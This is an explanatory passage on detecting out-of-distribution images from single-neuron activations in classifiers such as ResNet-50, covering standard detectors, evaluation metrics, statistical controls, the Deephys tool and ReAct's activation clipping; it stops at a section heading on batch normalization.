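# Single-neuron activations as signals of out-of-distribution inputs

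## Classifiers, neurons and out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its neural network learns from labelled examples, and its measured accuracy holds for new pictures from the same source as those examples, called in-distribution or familiar inputs. In use, the classifier also receives pictures from elsewhere, called out-of-distribution (OOD) or novel inputs, which most often show something that is not on the list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, which a well-trained system should reject instead of labelling as a dish.

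Out-of-distribution detection tries to give each input a score that separates novel inputs from familiar ones. Most detectors compute that score from the class scores or from a whole layer of the network. A smaller group of methods measures individual neurons, the units that make up a layer, and compares how each one behaves on familiar and novel inputs.

### From a picture to a class score

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that appears in many OOD studies, is trained on ImageNet-1K, which contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph of a dog, for example, enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Early channels respond to edges and colours, while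 later ones build on these to respond to larger patterns such as fur or an ear. Most of these steps end in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Networks of this kind usually apply batch normalization, or BatchNorm, between the filter and the ReLU. During training, BatchNorm takes a channel's values over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns for that channel. After training, the network may have only one image to process, so it uses averages of the mean and variance that it stored during training. It therefore standardizes a novel image with statistics from the training images. If the image drives a channel far from its stored mean, normalization doesn't remove the deviation. The stored mean and variance are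 thus a rough record of the channel's normal behaviour.

ResNet-50's last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels, each a map of 7 by 7 values. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which gives the penultimate layer's vector z of 2,048 numbers. Each entry z_j is the activation of one neuron (or unit) for this photograph. Because the ReLU comes before the pooling, an activation cannot fall below zero, though it has no fixed upper limit. An activation already at zero therefore cannot drop further for an input that is even less like the pattern the neuron responds to. Pooling also discards position, so a strong response in one corner can give the same activation as a weak response everywhere. Vision transformers, the other main family of image classifiers, usually have no ReLU at this point, so their penultimate activations can be positive or negative.

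The last layer turns z into one score, or logit, for each class k:

`logit_k = Σ_j w_jk · z_j + b_k`

Here w_jk is the weight from neuron j to class k, and b_k is a constant for class k. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "beagle" adds 1 to the beagle logit; with a weight of −0.5 it would subtract 1. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total, which gives a probability for each class. The label is the class with the highest probability.

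### Why a novel picture still gets a confident label

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so some known class gets the highest probability whatever the input is. In an example from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), a network labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. The highest probability is often not low in such cases. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

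The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. If a classifier with three classes gives logits of 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of about 98%. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give the same probability, although the evidence for every class is much weaker.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a network only to tell trucks from cars does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog happens to match trucks on a feature that separates them from cars, the network classifies it as a truck with high confidence. The paper concludes that changing the scoring rule cannot fully fix this, because the network's features may lack the information needed to distinguish the dog.

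### Kinds of novelty

Researchers distinguish two ways inputs can differ from the training data. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane. Covariate shift changes how the images look but not their classes, as when a dog is blurry or drawn as a cartoon. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mostly targets semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognize it as a dog.

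This choice affects how to interpret a weak result. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors that work on a trained classifier without retraining it, and found them close to random guessing on small covariate shifts of ImageNet. That is a failure if the goal is to catch every change in the camera, but it is close to the desired behaviour if the goal is to catch only new classes.

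Novel classes also differ in how much they resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. For a classifier trained on it, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses CIFAR-100, which has classes such as bottles and apples, as near novelty. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so their images look similar apart from their subjects. Far novelty includes handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level appearance. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on a detector that combines several classifiers, describes near sets as having only semantic shift and far sets as adding a substantial covariate shift. A neuron that reacts to a far set may therefore be reacting to contrast or texture rather than to the absence of a known class, so near novelty is a cleaner test of whether it detects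 unfamiliar classes.

### AUROC and FPR95

The literature mainly uses two metrics. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen novel one. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. An AUROC of 20% is as informative as one of 80%, since reversing the sign of the score converts one into the other.

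FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) measures a detector at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of novel inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. This definition treats familiar inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, so their FPR at 95% is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of novel ones. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided that the sign of the score is reversed when the convention changes.

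A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested softmax confidence as a detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as novel inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, yet the detector accepted 34.7% of the novel images at the 95% threshold. The two measures can even move in opposite directions, as one of the energy score results below shows.

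### Detectors that use the whole network

The simplest detector is maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class. A low value counts as a sign of novelty. This detector works better than the noise example suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel still obtained an AUROC of 90% on the same noise, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence.

Max logit scores an input by the classifier's largest output before the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with many similar classes, where a familiar picture can get a low probability because several labels nearly fit. On a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 points.

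The energy score combines all the logits in one number, `−log Σ_k exp(logit_k)`, and higher energy indicates novelty. In the three-class example above, the strong logits give an energy of about −5.0 and the weak ones about −1.0, although both produce the same softmax probabilities. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six novel datasets, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. On the house numbers, however, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

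Mahalanobis distance uses z itself. It requires the average z of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the distance from the new input to the nearest class average, `min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)`. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little.

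The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each feature vector to length one and measures the distance from a new input's vector to its k-th closest neighbour among the stored training vectors. Nearest-neighbour detection doesn't require class averages or assumptions about the shape of the data.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, these five detectors gave the following AUROCs on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K:

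| Detector | Computed from | Near novelty | Far novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | probabilities | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Max logit | logits | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | logits | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | z | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | z | 71.1% | 90.2% |

The gap between the columns is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets for ImageNet, since they labelled them near or far by how hard they were for detectors. The order of the rows also varies between benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, nearest neighbours performed best of these five methods on both near and far novelty.

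Mahalanobis distance performs poorly for a reason that also matters for single neurons. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many networks the length of z varies far more than the method assumes, so inputs with a longer z look more novel, whatever they show. Plain single-colour images often pass as familiar because they produce little activity. Scaling z to length one before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. Logit-based scores err in the opposite direction. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) explains that a novel input with an unusually long z can get a large logit even when z points towards no class in particular. The same strong activity can therefore count as evidence of novelty in one detector and of familiarity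 in another.

### What a single neuron could show

All five detectors merge many neurons into one number, which leaves open whether a single neuron carries a usable signal of novelty. Some evidence suggests that the signal is unevenly spread. Li and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance on all of z with a version restricted to the most useful directions in the feature space, which they selected using the novel images. The restricted version's AUROC was more than 10 points higher on average. But the directions that helped with one novel dataset made detection worse on others, and a real detector has no novel images with which to select them. These directions also mix many neurons, so the result does not show that a single neuron would be enough.

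In some cases there may be no signal to find. Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Another difficulty is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated patterns. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron represented a shared quality such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but in experiments of this kind they did not. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so some neurons represent several. A normal-looking activation is therefore weak evidence that an object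 is familiar. In a classifier trained to recognize cats but not cars, a neuron like this one could respond to a car exactly as it does to a cat.

Single neurons could signal an out-of-distribution input in two ways. A neuron may respond to something new in the input, with an activation outside the range that familiar inputs produce. ReAct, a method that caps very large activations, is based on an observation of this kind. The other possibility, proposed in the Familiarity Hypothesis, is that neurons that normally respond to known classes stay inactive, so the network detects only the absence of something familiar. Class scores are not enough to distinguish these cases, because each logit is a weighted sum of activations. A low max logit can mean that neurons with positive weights are inactive or that neurons with negative weights are active, and finding out which requires looking at the individual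 activations.

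## Testing whether one neuron tells novel inputs from familiar ones

A researcher can test a neuron by recording its activation on familiar and novel images, then measuring how well the activation separates the two groups. This doesn't require retraining the network. But several choices in the test's design can hide a difference related to novelty or produce one that isn't.

### Choosing what to record

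In a convolutional network, some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, and others use it to mean one position in the channel's activation map, as Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation*. OOD studies mostly use it to mean a channel's value after pooling, such as one of the 2,048 values in ResNet-50's penultimate layer.

The penultimate layer is the usual choice because it feeds the class scores directly, but it may not be the most informative. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) found that intermediate layers carry equally rich information for OOD detection. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that the best combination of layers changes with the model and the dataset. But trying several layers means testing more neurons, which makes a lucky result more likely.

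The next choice is whether to record before or after the ReLU. Recording before it preserves the difference between values just below the threshold and values far below, which all become zero after it. *COMBOOD* (2026), for example, uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation function. But later layers never receive the negative values, so differences among them don't affect the network's output. In many recent networks, the question doesn't arise. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and only two have a ReLU at the penultimate layer. In the other eight, a negative activation is not unusual in itself.

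The measured gap between novel and familiar inputs also depends on how each channel's map is pooled into one number. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the map discards the height of its peak and the spread of its values. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they compared each neuron's average over CIFAR-10 with its average over Textures, a set of texture close-ups. The gap was consistently larger when they recorded each map's maximum than when they recorded its mean. Part of this increase may be due to the larger scale of the maximum values. If the maximum were always five times the mean, the gap would be five times as large, but the neuron would separate the images no better.

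Detection results are a better guide, but they are mixed. With a nearest-neighbour detector on an ImageNet-trained Swin-B transformer, using each map's maximum instead of its mean lowered the average AUROC from 87.0% to 85.5%, while adding a multiple of the map's standard deviation to its mean raised it to 91.6%. *Catalyst* (2026) also reports that channel statistics from before pooling improve detection. A study of single neurons could therefore reasonably record the mean, maximum and standard deviation, if they are counted as three tests per neuron.

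### Building the reference profile

The reference profile summarises the neuron's activations on familiar data: their mean and spread, how often they are zero, and the range that covers most of them. The images used to build the profile should come from the same distribution as the training set but not from the training set itself. The network has already been fitted to its training images, so a neuron may respond more strongly to them than to new photographs of the same classes. A comparison with novel images would then partly measure whether an image was in the training set. The comparison also needs its own familiar images, separate from those used to build the profile.

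A profile doesn't always require much data. Guglielmo and Masana found that a small number of familiar images was enough to build theirs, and that held-out images worked. But their profile has a different purpose, which is to describe the typical shape of the whole activation vector. It sorts each image's activations by size before averaging, so it doesn't record which neuron produced which value.

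An overall profile pools all classes, so it can hide that an activation is unusual for the class the network predicts. A per-class profile instead compares the image with held-out members of the predicted class. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 4 on beagles and close to 0 on nearly everything else. If the network labels an image a beagle and the neuron's activation is 1, that activation is high compared with the overall profile but low compared with the held-out beagles.

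Per-class profiles are harder to estimate. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if half go into the profile, 25 remain for the comparison. With 25 familiar and 100 novel images, the AUROC of a neuron that can't tell them apart has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around 50%, so a result of 60% is only weak evidence that a neuron can.

### Comparing the two sets of activations

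AUROC works for a single neuron as it does for any other score. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five familiar images and 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 on five novel ones, and that a low activation counts as a sign of novelty. Each of the 25 pairs of one familiar and one novel image counts as 1 if the familiar activation is higher, one half if the two are equal, and 0 if the familiar activation is lower.

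| Familiar activation | Lower novel activations | Ties | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The total is 18.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 74%. If high activation were treated as the sign of novelty, the same data would give 26%. Before the final test, the researcher therefore has to settle whether high or low activation indicates novelty.

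Theory alone can't tell us whether activations will be higher for familiar or novel inputs. Some detectors are based on the assumption that familiar inputs have a higher mean activation than novel ones and the same standard deviation. If so, the ratio of mean to standard deviation should be higher for familiar inputs. Guglielmo and Masana tested this prediction on the four main OpenOOD set-ups, and it was wrong in three.

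AUROC also misses neurons whose activations on novel inputs fall both above and below their familiar values. If a neuron gives 2, 2, 3 and 3 on familiar images and 0, 0, 5 and 5 on novel ones, its AUROC is 50%, although the two groups share no values. Scoring each activation by its distance from the familiar mean of 2.5 raises the AUROC to 100%. Methods such as *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) handle this by measuring how common an activation is on familiar data.

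Another option is to compare histograms. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, did this for language models, with 100 sentences per class. They sorted each neuron's values into 50 bins and measured how much the two histograms differed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A histogram can reveal a change of any shape, but 100 values in 50 bins leave an average of two per bin. With so few, even two samples from the same distribution would show a positive divergence, so the result needs to be compared with the divergence between two familiar samples.

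### How well a useless neuron can score

A researcher who tests all 2,048 neurons and reports the best one will find an apparent signal even when none exists. With n familiar and m novel images, the AUROC of a useless neuron varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about

`√((n + m + 1) / (12 · n · m))`

With 100 images of each kind, a useless neuron's score has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points around 50%. The highest of 2,048 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 2,048 useless neurons would score about 64%. Around 15 of them would exceed 60%. If the researcher can also decide after seeing the results whether high or low activation marks an image as novel for each neuron, the best score rises to about 65%.

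Using more images quickly lowers the AUROC that uninformative neurons reach by chance. With 10,000 novel and 10,000 familiar images, the best of 2,048 such neurons would reach only about 51.4%. With 100 of each, a neuron needs an AUROC of about 67% to pass a 5% significance test that corrects for testing 2,048 neurons.

Real neurons are correlated, so these figures are only a guide. A permutation test avoids the assumption of independence. It keeps each image's activations together, randomly reassigns the labels "familiar" and "novel", and records the best AUROC across all neurons. Many repetitions show what the search achieves by luck. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, uses a test of this kind on classifiers fitted to a network's features. It shuffles the labels 100 times and calculates

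`p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / 101`

The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.01. That is low enough for one search over the whole layer, but far too high for 2,048 separate p-values that still need correcting for multiple comparisons.

A simpler check is to measure the best neuron's AUROC on familiar and novel images that weren't used to select it. If luck alone explains its 64%, its expected AUROC on these images is 50%.

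### Confirming the result on other novel datasets

Testing on fresh images from the same novel dataset, however many, cannot rule out that the neuron responds to something peculiar to that dataset. A neuron that responds to foliage, for example, could separate ImageNet from a collection of plant photographs very well and still be useless for separating it from images of house numbers.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the size of this effect for fitted detectors. Under the usual protocol, they fitted a detector on one half of a novel dataset and tested it on the other half. Under the hold-out protocol, they kept the test images the same but fitted the detector on the benchmark's other novel datasets. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with these average AUROCs:

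| Input to a fitted linear detector | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 random directions in z | 69.35% | 58.44% | 75.11% | 54.70% |
| 13 summaries of class distances | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| All of z | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

The 13 summaries describe how far an image lies from the class averages, but not which class is near. They lost much less than the random directions, which had the same number of fitted weights. Lee and Kang conclude that the loss depends mainly on whether the input reveals the class, since novel datasets differ in which familiar classes they resemble.

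Their explanation is geometric. For each novel dataset, draw an arrow from the average familiar image to the average novel one, in a space that accounts for how familiar features vary. A detector fitted on that dataset can follow its own arrow, while one fitted on the other datasets follows their average arrow. The separation lost is

`length of the dataset's arrow · (1 − cos θ)`

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The mean cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for those that expose it. At a cosine of 0.42, a detector loses 58% of the separation that it would have had on a dataset it was fitted to.

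A single neuron is also a direction in z and often responds to particular classes, so the same loss is likely when a researcher picks a neuron for its score on one dataset. The remedy is to use some novel datasets to choose the neuron and decide whether high or low activation indicates novelty, then report the AUROC on others. Lee and Kang found one case where tuning on a single dataset did no harm. They tuned one constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset, and performance on the other datasets did not drop. Picking one neuron is also a single choice, but most neurons reveal class identity, whereas the constant only balanced two quantities that do not.

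### Dataset averages and single images

Averaging over a dataset shows whether a neuron behaves differently across two collections of images, but a detector has to classify one image at a time, which is much harder. Suppose a neuron's values before the ReLU are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 1.0 on familiar images and 0.8 on novel ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, the difference between the averages is 14 times its standard error, too large to be chance, but the AUROC for telling novel images from familiar ones is only 56%.

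Recent work that compares neurons one by one often reports averages. Hassan and colleagues plotted the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel's map in a ResNet-50, averaged over the whole test set. In most channels, all three were higher for ImageNet than for Textures. The per-unit plots in *ReAct* (2021) also summarize whole datasets. Such plots show that activations shift and in which direction, but not how much the activations of individual images overlap between datasets.

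Small shifts can still be useful in combination. If 100 independent neurons each had the 56% AUROC of the example above, their sum would reach 92%. The more of their variation the neurons share, the smaller this gain is.

### Controlling for narrow datasets

ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, while a novel dataset may cover only a few. If the novel dataset contains only orchids, neurons that respond to wheels, keyboards or fur will barely activate on it. Comparing it with all of ImageNet will then make these neurons appear to detect novelty, even though they would also barely activate on photographs of daisies, a familiar class.

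The control is a familiar dataset as narrow as the novel one. The researcher picks the same number of familiar classes, as close as possible in subject to the novel ones, and measures how well the neuron separates them from the remaining familiar images. Repeating this with different classes gives the range of AUROCs that narrowness alone produces. The neuron's AUROC on the novel dataset is evidence that it detects novelty only if it lies outside that range.

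Some datasets commonly used as novel inputs need this control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (2024) suggests that images in Textures rarely produce large responses because most show only a texture. It makes a similar point about iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs with relatively simple backgrounds. A low activation on either dataset may therefore reflect a plain image, which could also come from a familiar class.

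Researchers can also use a broader novel dataset, such as *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, chosen to look much like ImageNet photographs. Framing can still affect the score. Zooming in on a familiar photograph of an ostrich lowered its rank under ReAct's score by 39.6% without changing the network's prediction, so the familiar and novel images should match in zoom and background as well as breadth.

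Ponde and colleagues applied a control of this kind to road photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet. They averaged the penultimate activations over a set of Indian road images and divided by the total, which gives each neuron's typical share of the activity, Q(k). For a new image with shares P(k), they calculated the KL divergence:

`D = Σ_k P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k))`

Turkish road images had consistently higher divergences than held-out Indian ones. Both groups show roads, so the breadth of the dataset cannot explain the result, although different cameras or image quality could. Since roads in another country are a covariate shift, the measure is sensitive to more than new classes. However, sleeping and standing cats had nearly identical divergences from a profile of sleeping cats.

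They also tested two subjects that are not ImageNet classes: rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and microscope images. By this measure, images of each subject resembled one another less than images of cats, dogs or cars did. Because the measure compares shares of activation, the divergence from the original pattern is zero if every neuron's activation halves. The measure also sums over all neurons, so it cannot be used to identify which ones changed.

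An untrained network is another useful control. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded how often each connection between neurons made a large contribution, then compared these frequencies between classes. In a trained ResNet-50, the average difference between classes was 0.227 on ImageNet but 0.078 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. In an untrained ResNet-50, it fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.0086 to 0.0031. Some of the drop may therefore come from the images or the choice of classes rather than from what the network learned. InceptionV3's results are harder to explain this way, because the difference fell from 0.365 to 0.064 in the trained network but rose from 0.008 to 0.026 in the untrained one.

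### Deephys

Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) developed *Deephys*, a tool for comparing neurons across datasets. A user supplies a layer's activations, the class scores and the images. For each neuron, Deephys shows, side by side, the images from each dataset that activate it most. Given a misclassified image, it can also list the neurons that respond most strongly to it.

For each neuron, Deephys reports an activation ratio, the highest activation on the new dataset divided by the highest on the familiar one. Sarkar and colleagues compared ImageNet with ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes. In a ResNet-18, they described three penultimate neurons:

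| Neuron | Strongest responses in ImageNet | Activation ratio on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | animals or birds in water | 61.4% |
| 15 | ancient buildings | 86.6% |
| 30 | hourglasses and similar objects | 81.6% |

The neurons responded to similar subjects in the drawings, usually less strongly. However, each maximum comes from a single image, and a larger dataset is more likely to include one that produces an extreme activation. ImageNet Sketch has fewer images than ImageNet, and this difference alone tends to lower the ratio. A comparison with an equally small sample of familiar photographs would show how large this effect is.

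Deephys also calculates a "novelty score" for each neuron. It averages the neuron's activation within each class, takes the highest class average on each dataset, and subtracts the new dataset's value from the familiar one's. If the highest class average is 5 on familiar photographs and 3 on new sketches, the score is 2. A high score therefore means that the neuron responds more weakly to the new data, although Sarkar and colleagues, who keep only positive scores, describe them as a sign that the neuron detected novel information. Their examples also link novelty to a weaker response. One neuron reached 110% of its ImageNet maximum on ImageNetV2, a set of ordinary photographs, and 67% on Stylized ImageNet, whose images imitate paintings. They count the Stylized ImageNet images as more novel for that neuron.

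The Deephys paper attributes the high novelty scores on Stylized ImageNet to the additional painting information in the images. But the score measures only a loss of the neurons' usual response. A neuron that responded unusually strongly to painted images would get a negative score, which Deephys discards. The score therefore cannot be used to decide whether neurons respond to something new or only respond less when something familiar is missing.

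The experiments with coloured digits show more clearly what neurons respond to. Sarkar and colleagues gave each class of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its own colour and trained a small network with 50 penultimate neurons. They then swapped the colours between digits. Neuron 2, which had responded most strongly to pink fives, still responded to the digit's shape, with an activation ratio of 71.3%. Neurons 4 and 34 responded to colour even when it appeared on different digits, with ratios of 91% and 83.5%, so their activations gave little sign that a digit was in the wrong colour. When the researchers used new colours instead, the response could fall sharply. A neuron for dark yellow reached 83.6% of its maximum activation where that colour was still present, but only 23.4% with the new set.

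To detect this change of preference, Deephys correlates each neuron's class averages on the two datasets and subtracts the absolute value of the correlation from one to get a "spurious score". A high score means that the neuron no longer favours the same classes. Oddly, a neuron that exactly reversed its order of preference would score zero, because its correlation of −1 has an absolute value of one.

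Deephys also links specific mistakes to neurons that respond to familiar categories. The ResNet-18 classified a sketch of brain coral as wool, and the neurons most active on the sketch were ones that responded to wool in ImageNet photographs. It also classified a sketch of a soccer ball as honeycomb, and the sketch activated neurons for honeycomb. A convolutional vision transformer classified a painting of an electric locomotive as a passenger car, and its most active neuron reached 91.3% of its maximum on ImageNet. A detector that checked only for activations outside that neuron's normal range would not have flagged the painting.

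In all of these examples, neurons that had learned one pattern responded to it, or to something similar, in a new setting, so no neuron needed to represent novelty itself. But every dataset in the study contains only the training classes, so Sarkar and colleagues did not test how neurons respond to new ones. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports a similar pattern for new classes, but in sparse features extracted from a network rather than in its neurons. Novel images activated the features typical of their predicted class, though more weakly than true members of that class did, and barely activated the features of other classes. If neurons behave the same way, the weaker activation could easily look normal against an overall profile, because moderate activations are common across a thousand classes. It would stand out only against the profile of the predicted class.

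## Looking for neurons that fire too strongly

Deephys discards a neuron's score if the neuron responds more strongly to new data than to familiar data. The best-known study of such neurons is *ReAct*, which Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li published in 2021. They found that novel images activate some neurons in an ImageNet classifier unusually strongly. Their detector reduces these high activations instead of counting them as signs of novelty, because a strong response can make a novel image look familiar.

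### Average activations on familiar and novel images

Sun, Guo and Li recorded the activations of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They plotted each neuron's mean and standard deviation over ImageNet and over iNaturalist, which served as an out-of-distribution dataset. The ImageNet means were nearly the same for every neuron. The iNaturalist means varied much more and were positively skewed, with more neurons far above the typical value than equally far below it. The means were also skewed on Textures and on two scene datasets, SUN and Places. An appendix to *ReAct* shows that images of random noise also produce overly high activations.

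Part of the skew may come from the ReLU. A neuron that averages 0.5 on familiar images can drop by at most 0.5 on novel ones, but it can rise by any amount. So a dataset that makes the means very uneven will also tend to skew them. The plots also show dataset averages, so they don't describe single images.

High activations affect a detector because they can raise the logits. If a neuron's activation reaches 6 on an unfamiliar plant and its weight to "daisy" is 0.5, it adds 3 to the daisy logit. This makes the plant look more familiar under the energy score.

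### Clipping the activations

ReAct replaces each penultimate activation z with

`min(z, c)`

and computes the logits from the results. All neurons share the same limit c. With c = 1, activations of 0.3, 0.8 and 6 become 0.3, 0.8 and 1, so the neuron in the example adds only 0.5 to the daisy logit. The detector then calculates the energy score, or another score based on the logits, as usual. The network needs no retraining.

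Sun, Guo and Li set c at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, which was 1.00 for this network. They picked that percentile from seven candidates, using random noise as the novel images, so the choice did not depend on the four novel datasets in the final test. Averaged over those four, the results were:

| Percentile | Limit c | FPR95 | AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
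| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gives about half of the improvement in FPR95. When the clipping threshold c is too low, clipping also removes the differences between neurons that the classifier needs to identify familiar classes. With c at the 10th percentile, the classifier is almost always wrong and the detector is close to guessing. Setting c at the 90th percentile lowers accuracy slightly, but the classifier can avoid this loss by using the original activations for any image that the detector accepts.

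The improvement varied between datasets. FPR95 fell from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist, but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures. The gains were also smaller for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where average FPR95 over six novel datasets fell from 35.60% to 32.91%. On one of the six, a set of cropped scene photographs, FPR95 rose from 10.19% to 16.99%.

Clipping worked best in the penultimate layer. When Sun, Guo and Li clipped the output of the first of ResNet-50's four stages, average FPR95 rose to 84.83%, far worse than with no clipping. Clipping after the third stage gave 63.87%, still worse than no clipping, although AUROC was slightly better. They attribute this to early layers responding to simple patterns such as edges, which familiar and novel images share.

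### Why clipping should affect novel images more

ReAct's theoretical argument treats a neuron's activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a normally distributed value with everything below zero replaced by zero. If the normal distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, clipping at c lowers the average activation by

`σ · φ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ) · [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]`

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. If μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is one standard deviation above the mean, and the reduction from clipping is 0.121 − 0.079 = 0.042. Doubling σ to 1 puts the limit only half a standard deviation above the mean and raises the reduction to 0.352 − 0.154 = 0.198, nearly five times as much.

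Sun, Guo and Li assume that novel activations have a wider spread and a positive skew. In their model, both increase the amount by which clipping lowers activations. At σ = 0.5, for example, stretching the upper half of the distribution by 40% and shrinking the lower half by the same proportion raises the reduction from 0.042 to 0.137. Clipping should therefore lower novel activations more than familiar ones, and the same should hold for the logits.

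That last step also requires each class's weights to have a positive sum. Sun, Guo and Li point out that adding the same constant to every weight can ensure this without changing the softmax probabilities. However, doing so also adds a multiple of the image's total activation to every logit, which changes the energy score. They did not impose the condition in their main experiments, so those results do not depend on it.

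In the worked example, the average activation before clipping is 0.542 at the narrower spread and 0.698 at the wider one. After clipping, both averages are exactly 0.5, because the limits of 0 and 1 are equally far from the underlying mean. The detector would then have to separate the images in this example by which neurons are active and how their activity matches the class weights.

### Batch normalization as a possible cause

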